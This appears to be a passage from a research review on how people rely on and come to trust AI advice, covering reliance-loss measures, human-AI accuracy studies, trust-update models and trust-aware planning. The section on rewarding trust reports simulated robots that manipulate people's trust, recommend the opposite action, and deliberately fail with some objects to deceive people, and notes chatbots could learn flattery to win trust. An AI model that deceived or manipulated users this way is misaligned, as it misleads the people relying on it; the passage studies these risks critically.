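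| Mis-reliant benchmark | Ideal decision-maker's score when limited to the person's reliance level | 87 |
| Observed performance | The person's score | 77 |

The mis-reliant benchmark is 87 because an ideal decision-maker who could follow the program only 17 times would follow it on 17 of the 20 scans where only the program was right. They would use the doctor's answer for the other 13 scans, and 10 of those answers would be right.

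The framework then divides each loss by the most that combining the two answers could add, which is 90 − 80 = 10:

reliance loss = (90 − 87) / 10 = 0.3

discrimination loss = (87 − 77) / 10 = 1.0

The losses add up to more than 1 because the doctor did worse than the baseline. The doctor lost 3 points by following the program too rarely and 10 by following it on the wrong scans. Training this doctor to recognise the program's errors could therefore help much more than adjusting their overall trust.

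By this definition, the doctor under-relies on the program, although the traditional measure gave an over-reliance rate of 75%. Guo and colleagues developed the framework partly because of contradictions like this one. In several experiments, people did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, yet most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice.

The results depend heavily on what the available information reveals. Suppose the only clue is whether the lungs are scarred. The program is right in 17 of 20 disagreements about unscarred lungs and in 3 of 10 about scarred lungs. The benchmark falls from 90 to 84, and the loss from poor discrimination falls from 10 points to about 5. With no clue, the ideal decision-maker would follow the program every time and score 80. A doctor who followed it in two thirds of disagreements, to match its success rate, would average 76.7.

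Researchers rarely know how much the information reveals about errors, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit treats every case as unique, which amounts to assuming that the information reveals every error. The lower limit groups similar cases and finds the best choice for each group. They used the upper limit to re-analyse three earlier experiments and report that the lower limit led to the same conclusions.

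- **Spotting fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan):** the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. The experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from combining the two.
- **Law-school admission questions (Bansal and colleagues):** participants with AI advice beat both the AI and people working alone, but stayed far below the benchmark. The original paper suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this cost them little compared with following it on the wrong questions.
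- **Predicting re-arrest (Fogliato and colleagues):** participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The last result agrees with the other evidence on making people answer first.

The framework assumes that the person chooses one of two answers, so it does not fit tasks where people can settle on a number in between. Discrimination loss can occur because a doctor misjudges either the program's ability or their own.

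### Two reviews of human-AI combinations

In most experiments, people working with AI do better than people working alone, but not better than whichever of the person and the AI does best alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023 and measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Combinations scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below the better of the person and the AI.

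Combinations of people and AI outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when it was stronger. The review illustrates this with two tasks from the same research team. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. On hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI.

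Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The formula supports this. Assuming that errors were independent and that people always chose one of the two answers, it implies that they settled about 86% of disagreements correctly on the bird task but only 60% on the review task.

Most of those systems were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover only generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which uses AI agents to find studies and extract their results. In the October 2026 run of 420 papers, people with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations scored 0.35 below the better of the two, or 0.20 below when eight outlying experiments were excluded. Using the higher of two noisy averages as the baseline probably makes combinations look slightly worse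 than they are. However, two sets of studies with almost no overlap produced similar results, which is good evidence that the shortfall persists with generative AI.

The newer analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. This makes sense, because someone who does a separate part of a job does not have to judge which of two complete answers is right. But the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and did not establish that dividing the work caused the better results.

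### Can people still improve on stronger systems?

People can improve on a more accurate AI only if they are right in some cases where it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared online participants with GPT-5-mini on knowledge, fact-finding, reading and deception-detection questions. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The participants were right and the model wrong on 8.9%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have reached about 78%. Choosing between the answers based on the model's and the participants' confidence reached 69.3%.

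The gain was small partly because the model's accuracy was hard to match. These shares imply that whoever chose between the answers would have had to settle roughly three quarters of the disagreements correctly just to do as well as the model. The model's confidence was also of little help in choosing, since it was similar for right and wrong answers.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied people and models whose accuracy was more evenly matched. They selected 3,957 items on which both make many mistakes, including questions about deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of the items, and committees of three people were right on 62.5%.

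| Who was right | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% |
| Only the model | 15.5% |
| Only the people | 12.7% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

Here, settling more than 55% of the disagreements correctly would have beaten the model, and perfect selection would have reached 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, even the best automated selection rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. The researchers picked the best rules using the test results, so this comparison was biased in the rules' favor.

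Showing people the AI's suggestions also made them less useful as a check on it. When people chose from three answers suggested by Sonnet, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on questions it got right. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people's answers had become more like the model's, so consulting them added less. The team did not treat this as a randomised comparison, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

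The most promising approach is to give people evidence instead of an answer. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. According to Xu and colleagues, that study achieved better results by combining human and AI judgements. Human judgements may also be more useful than those of a second AI. In Shi and colleagues' data, human errors correlated with a model's errors at 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60.

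So people can still make a somewhat stronger system more accurate, but mostly in principle. Both teams used online participants instead of specialists, and Shi and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that models had nearly mastered, where people have few errors to correct.

### Decisions without a known right answer

All these models depend on knowing the right answers, so they are open to Benk and Sokol's objection that many decisions have no known right answer, stable standard or fixed problem. They use a distinction from decision theory between small-world problems, where people can list the options and possible outcomes, and large-world problems, where they cannot. Leonard Savage, whose work underlies the kind of ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework, thought it "ridiculous" to apply decision theory to large-world problems.

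In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker caught in a storm can follow the tool's advice, wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. An experiment that offered only a choice between two paths would remove the last three options and turn a large-world problem into a small one. Benk and Sokol argue that many studies do this without acknowledging it. They say that Guo and colleagues' framework works only because someone has already settled what the decision is about.

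Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that before researchers conclude that people decide badly, they must give participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. This includes the possible actions, how the researchers will score them, and how the information shown relates to the truth. Of 39 studies that found flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

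One example is a study in which people use an AI's prediction to decide whether to book a flight. Suppose a participant gains 10 points for booking a flight that leaves on time, loses 40 for booking one that is late, and gets nothing for not booking. Booking is worthwhile only if the chance of a delay is below 20%. If the AI predicts "on time" and such predictions are right 75% of the time, the chance of a delay is 25%, so the participant should not book. Researchers who compared the choice only with the AI's prediction and the outcome would count not booking as under-reliance whenever the flight left on time.

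If the researchers did not explain the scoring, participants would have to guess how bad a delay was, and their choices would reflect different goals. The same problem arises if participants don't know how accurate the AI is, as in the experiments on film details.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Hullman and colleagues apply their standard to studies that judge decisions as good or bad, and Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. They disagree about studies that do not meet the standard. Benk and Sokol read Hullman and colleagues as treating these studies as mainly descriptive, which would rule out judging many of the most important decisions. Benk and Sokol would instead ask whether the person considered suitable goals and options and chose a sensible strategy.

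Real tasks fall along a range:

| Task | Can researchers score the decision? |
|---|---|
| Predicting a flight delay | Yes, once the flight has left |
| Finding a tumour on a scan | Mostly; a biopsy can settle the diagnosis, but someone must decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm |
| Choosing a cancer treatment | Partly; survival estimates can be checked, but patients weigh side effects differently |
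| Choosing a career | Hardly; goals change, and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out |
| Responding to a family dispute | Hardly; the people involved may not agree on what a good outcome is |

Hullman and colleagues' standard is clearly right for tasks at the top of the table, because without it researchers cannot distinguish poor judgement from a different understanding of the task. A joint-accuracy figure would mean little for tasks at the bottom, but Benk and Sokol do not yet offer a tested measure to replace it. They also concede that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends in injury.

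Many conversations with chatbots include both questions whose answers can be checked and questions whose answers can't. Someone deciding whether to leave a job may ask how much notice the contract requires and whether they would be happier elsewhere. Researchers can use the contract to judge whether the person was right to rely on the first answer, but they have no comparable standard for the second.

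## Models in which trust changes over time

The formulas for joint accuracy treat each decision separately, but people carry trust over from one decision to the next. A program's mistake on Monday may lead a doctor to reject its correct finding on Tuesday. Researchers have modelled how trust responds to a system's successes and failures, and some have built systems that use these models to plan their behaviour.

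### Updating trust after each result

In 1992, Lee and Moray modelled trust as a time series. As Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe it, trust at each moment depended on trust at the previous moment, performance on the task and whether the automation had failed. A simplified version is

trust now = *a* × trust before + *b* × performance − *c* × fault

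where fault is 1 if the automation has just failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.2, *c* is 0.3 and performance stays at 0.7. Trust of 0.7 then holds steady until a fault lowers it to 0.40. Over the next three rounds it recovers only to 0.46, 0.51 and 0.55, although the system is working again.

This equation subtracts the same amount for a user's first fault as for their hundredth. It can also produce values outside the scale. For example, if trust is 0.2 and performance falls to 0, a fault gives a trust value of −0.14.

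Guo and Yang avoid both problems by keeping two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. The totals define a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible each level of trust is.

after a success: α increases by *w*ₛ

after a failure: β increases by *w*_f

mean trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose a doctor's trust starts at α = 2 and β = 2, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 2 to β. After three successes and one failure, α is 5 and β is 4, so mean trust is 5/9, or about 0.56. The table shows how mean trust changes after each outcome when the failure comes last or first.

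| Order of results | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success, success, failure | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Failure, success, success, success | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The model incorporates three patterns from earlier experiments: trust depends on previous trust, failures usually affect it more than successes, and it becomes more stable with experience. A second failure would lower the doctor's trust from 0.56 to 0.45. If the totals were (50, 40), the same failure would lower trust by only about one percentage point.

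An early failure lowers average trust over the four scans more than a later one does, but trust at the end is the same because the totals ignore order. For real people, order may affect final trust too. In experiments by Desai and colleagues, early robot failures led to much lower trust than later ones. If that effect outlasts the session, simple totals won't capture it.

The equations also show when long experience produces calibrated trust. For a system with constant reliability *r*, trust approaches

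long-run trust = *r w*ₛ / (*r w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f)

With the doctor's weights and a reliability of 80%, this is 0.67. If trust stands for the chance that the program is right, the doctor will under-trust it by 13 percentage points however many scans they see. Equal weights would give 0.80. But a doctor may give failures more weight because they do more harm, and then the number is no longer an estimate of reliability.

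Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who looked for threats with the help of four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. The researchers predicted each person's trust from the drones' results, the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model. Guo and Yang had adapted the older model to use only the drones' performance, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

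The model did not suit participants whose trust swung widely, or the four who reported almost no trust throughout. The weights may also depend on the task. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updated its trust estimate during a robot's task instead of only at the end, and found weights of 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure. With those weights, long-run trust in a system that succeeds 80% of the time would be 0.77.

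### From trust to accepting advice

A model of trust needs a further rule to predict what people do. Bhat and colleagues use

chance of accepting advice = *t* + (1 − *t*)*p*

The person accepts the advice outright with probability *t*, which is their trust. Otherwise they decide for themselves, and choose the advised option anyway with probability *p*. If the doctor's trust is 0.56 and *p* is 0.3, the chance that the doctor chooses the advised option is 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.3, or about 0.69.

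The rule helps explain why trust and reliance are only weakly linked. A doctor with trust of just 0.2 would accept 92% of findings if *p*, the probability that they would have reached the same conclusion alone, were 0.9, but 44% if *p* were 0.3.

Shared values matter in Bhat and colleagues' model because advice succeeds only if, once the outcome is known, the recommended action was at least as good as the alternative by the person's own priorities. In their simulated search, deploying an armoured robot takes 10 units of time, and meeting a threat without it reduces health by 10 units. If the system recommends deploying the robot and there is a threat, the advice succeeds only if the person values a unit of health at least as much as a unit of time.

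| Weight the person gives to health | Loss with the robot | Loss without it | The advice counts as | Trust, starting from (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | A success | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | A failure | 0.56 → 0.45 |

The warning was accurate in both cases, but it lowered the second person's trust because they would rather have lost health than time. If *p* stayed at 0.3, their chance of accepting the next recommendation would fall from 0.69 to 0.62. A fall in trust therefore does not show whether a system has made mistakes or its priorities differ from the user's, and the two problems need different remedies.

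### Models fitted to repeated use of AI

The Beta model changes trust after every result, but people often report no change. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and said how likely they thought it was to be right in future.

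The researchers compared these answers with a Beta model in which successes and failures count equally:

expected belief = (*S* × starting belief + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures)

Here *S* is the number of past results that the starting belief is worth. With *S* = 10 and a starting belief of 70%, one success should raise the belief to 73% and one failure should lower it to 64%.

On average, beliefs moved about half as far as this benchmark (a slope of 0.49). This average combines the 67% of reports that did not change at all with the rest, which moved almost as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.95). People were more likely to change their answer when the result surprised them.

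This does not prove that people update correctly when they do update. Looking only at reports that changed leaves out small updates that people did not express, since someone whose belief has risen from 70% to 73% may not bother to move the slider. Still, an average learning rate can describe a group well even if it describes almost none of its members.

A single trust number also cannot represent a person who trusts some answers more than others. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, model how people learn to interpret an AI system's stated confidence, *c*. They relate the person's belief that the answer is right, *v*, to that confidence:

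log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The intercept *b* is baseline trust and the slope *w* is how much notice the person takes of the stated confidence. After each answer, the person compares what happened (*g* = 1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) with what they expected, and adjusts both:

change in *b* = learning rate × (*g* − *v*)

change in *w* = learning rate × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

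Under the model, the estimated average starting values were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Suppose a person with these values has a learning rate of 0.2 for both quantities and sees the AI give a wrong answer with 90% confidence.

| AI's stated confidence | Belief that it is right, before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 44% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% |
| 90% | 89% | 75% |

The confident mistake makes the person doubt confident answers more. It also makes them trust unconfident answers more, because they now think the confidence score means less.

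Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 people who judged whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was more common. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants could learn only from the confidence scores and the feedback after each of 50 trials. By the last ten trials, they judged 86% to 88% of answers correctly, whether the AI's confidence was accurate, too high or too low. When higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right, they reached only 69%, and 44% failed to learn the pattern.

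The model matched 75% of participants' decisions. Its full version uses different learning rates for baseline trust and sensitivity to confidence, and for right and wrong answers.

The results are encouraging for AI systems that are consistently over-confident, but the task made learning unusually easy. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the AI's answers correctly from its confidence alone, and the confidence scores of real language models are far less informative. Everyday users also rarely get immediate feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant's record affected reliance only when people learned the right answers. A trust model that updates after each success or failure must therefore account for which results users find out about.

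### Planning with an estimate of trust

A system that can predict trust can also plan around it. Researchers usually describe such planning as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- **States:** the situations the person and the system can be in, including the person's current trust.
- **Actions:** what the system can do, such as recommending one option or the other.
- **Transitions:** how likely each action is to lead to each new state, for example by raising or lowering trust.
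- **Rewards:** numbers that score the results, such as time saved minus harm done.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the rest of the history. The system chooses the action with the highest value:

value of an action = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one recommendation earns 5 points now but leaves trust low, so that the rest of the mission is worth 40 points. Another earns 3 and leaves trust high, so that the rest is worth 44. If γ is 0.9, their total values are 41 and 42.6, so the system chooses the second, giving up two points now to gain trust. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), trust instead determines how closely the person monitors the robot.

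Systems cannot observe trust directly. A partially observable Markov decision process therefore keeps a probability for each possible level of trust and revises these probabilities as the person acts. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used this method for a robot that clears a table. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and take the object. The team's rewards are:

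| Result | Water bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting the robot try a bottle carries no penalty, even if it fails. Letting it try the glass is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75%, the point at which the expected gain (0.75 × 3) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 9). The robot can therefore build trust with the bottles before it tries the glass.

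Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. Among 201 people who watched videos online, interventions with the trust-aware robot were 54% less common for the can and 31% less common for the glass. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot, nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and interventions for the glass were 71% less common. The trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both experiments.

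These results show that the order mattered, but they are weaker evidence that the robot needed to estimate trust. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. A model that included trust predicted people's interventions only slightly better than one without it, despite having more parameters. A robot that always took the safest objects first might have done as well, but the experiments did not include one.

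In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) let a system plan how much information to show. Participants wore light or heavy armour to search buildings for gunmen. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. A robot that was right 70% of the time recommended which armour to wear. It could also show a danger reading, or the reading plus seven thermal images.

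The system treated trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low. It estimated trust from whether people followed the advice and workload from how long they took to decide. The reward combined good decisions with speed, and the designers could change the weight of each.

Data from 196 people showed that more information did not always increase trust. Of the displays, the images were often the most likely to move people from high to low trust, because people could see when the robot was wrong. This drop in trust was useful because, without further evidence, people should have rejected every recommendation of light armour. Gunmen were present in half the buildings, so there was still a 30% chance of meeting them when the robot recommended light armour. The expected time for following this advice was therefore 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour.

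In two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people, the adaptive system's results fell between those of always showing the least information and always showing the most. Always showing the images led to the best decisions but took longer. The adaptive system therefore let designers choose a compromise between decision quality and speed.

It is also doubtful that the hidden state was trust. In the fitted model, people with high trust agreed with the robot 98% of the time and people with low trust disagreed more than 99% of the time. The state matches the behaviour so closely that "high trust" means little more than following the robot's advice.

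### Rewarding trust or rewarding calibration

A system that plans around a person's trust may manipulate that trust when doing so serves its goal. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advised a person on protective gear. In one version, distrustful people did the opposite of what the robot recommended. A robot rewarded only for the mission then recommended the opposite of the action that would help the mission, and sometimes deliberately lowered people's trust so that they would be more likely to reject its advice. In another version, distrustful people ignored the robot and decided for themselves, and the robot did not manipulate them.

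The researchers added a bonus for gaining trust that shrank as the mission went on, which mostly removed the manipulation. When simulated people started with trust of 0.67, the bonus barely affected the mission. When they started at 0.33, it raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but increased the average mission cost from 768 to 833.

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, developed a way to limit that cost. They give each level of trust a score φ and add this bonus in each round:

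bonus = γ × φ(trust after) − φ(trust before)

If γ is 1, the bonuses over a whole mission add up to φ(final trust) − φ(starting trust), so the robot cannot increase this total by repeatedly losing trust and winning it back. Designers can cap the loss of performance in advance by limiting how much φ can vary at the end of the mission. In simulations, a larger permitted loss made the robot give honest advice in more situations.

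In both simulations, trust increased only when the robot's advice matched the facts, so the robot could earn the bonus only by giving accurate advice. Chatbots can gain trust more easily, because people also trust longer answers, confident wording and agreement with their own views. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. A chatbot rewarded for its users' trust ratings could learn to use these tactics without becoming more accurate. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) likewise warns that maximising trust in language models risks encouraging over-reliance.

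Even a system that only gives its best answer can gain too much trust by choosing when to give it. Suppose a diagnostic program is right on 95% of fractures and 65% of tumours, and first shows a new user ten fractures that it reads correctly. In the Beta model, the user's trust rises from 0.50 at (2, 2) to 0.86 at (12, 2). If they trust the program equally on tumours, they will overestimate its accuracy there by 21 percentage points.

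An alternative is to reward a system for bringing trust closer to a target. Guo, Yang and Shi describe such a reward but do not simulate it. The table compares two simple rewards for a program that is right 60% of the time.

| Change in trust | Reward for gaining trust | Reward for closing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 → 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15 |
| 0.55 → 0.75 | +0.20 | 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 |
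| 0.85 → 0.65 | −0.20 | 0.25 − 0.05 = +0.20 |

The two rewards agree when trust is too low and conflict when it is too high. The second is the better aim, but it needs a good measure of reliability. If the target is too high, the system will earn rewards for encouraging over-trust. A system that people under-trust could also close the gap by performing worse. The chatbot built by Ding and colleagues tracks a signed gap between trust and trustworthiness, and corrections narrowed that gap in all six observed cases of over-trust. Corrections are better than merely lowering trust because the user also gets a better answer.

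A system might also calibrate trust by deceiving people. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that dropped the wine glass 90% of the time and could fail on purpose with any object. It first reached for the can to see whether the person trusted it enough to let it continue. If so, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. This plan had an average score of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust.

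The robot deceived people without being told to, because deception was the best way to earn the reward and it could not speak. A system that can talk should instead tell people that it often drops glasses. That would lower trust only where it is too high, whereas failing with bottles on purpose gives people a false idea of how well the robot handles bottles.

A safer design would reward good results on the task, forbid deliberate errors and use the calibration gap mainly as a check. It should also include other checks, because a person's average trust can match the system's average reliability even if the person follows the system in the wrong cases.

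### Path models and the direction of cause

Survey researchers use a different kind of model, the path model, which describes differences between people instead of changes over time. It is a diagram in which arrows stand for regression equations. If one variable affects another through a third, the third is called the mediator. Researchers estimate this indirect effect by multiplying the strengths of the arrows into and out of the mediator.

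In Rehman's (2026) model, beliefs about a system's performance and usability lead to reliance through emotional trust. In a survey of 345 university-educated adults who had used automated decision aids, people who rated a system as more reliable and responsive reported more emotional trust in it, and those with more emotional trust were more willing to rely on it.

A survey that asks everything at once cannot show whether beliefs, emotional trust or intention came first. Suppose beliefs about reliability correlate with emotional trust at 0.5, emotional trust correlates with intention to rely at 0.6, and beliefs correlate with intention at 0.3. These figures perfectly fit a chain in which beliefs affect emotional trust, which then affects intention, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. They fit just as well if the chain runs in reverse, or if emotional trust affects both beliefs and intention.

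| Possible explanation | Would raising emotional trust increase intention to rely? | Would improving beliefs about reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs → emotional trust → intention | Yes | Yes |
| Intention → emotional trust → beliefs | No | No |
| Emotional trust → both beliefs and intention | Yes | No |

More participants would make the three correlations more precise but would not help researchers choose between the explanations. A fourth factor, such as enthusiasm for technology, might also raise all the answers.

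A path model that treated bonding as the mediator between an AI's perceived emotional ability and the user's well-being would have the same weakness. Surveying people twice helps only if researchers measure the mediator before the outcome, and the year-long survey of Character.AI users did not measure the mediator first.

Researchers can learn whether warmth changes reliance by randomly assigning people to a warm or a cold assistant. They still cannot tell how much of the change came through emotional trust, because trust itself was not randomly assigned. A good mood, for example, could increase both trust and reliance.
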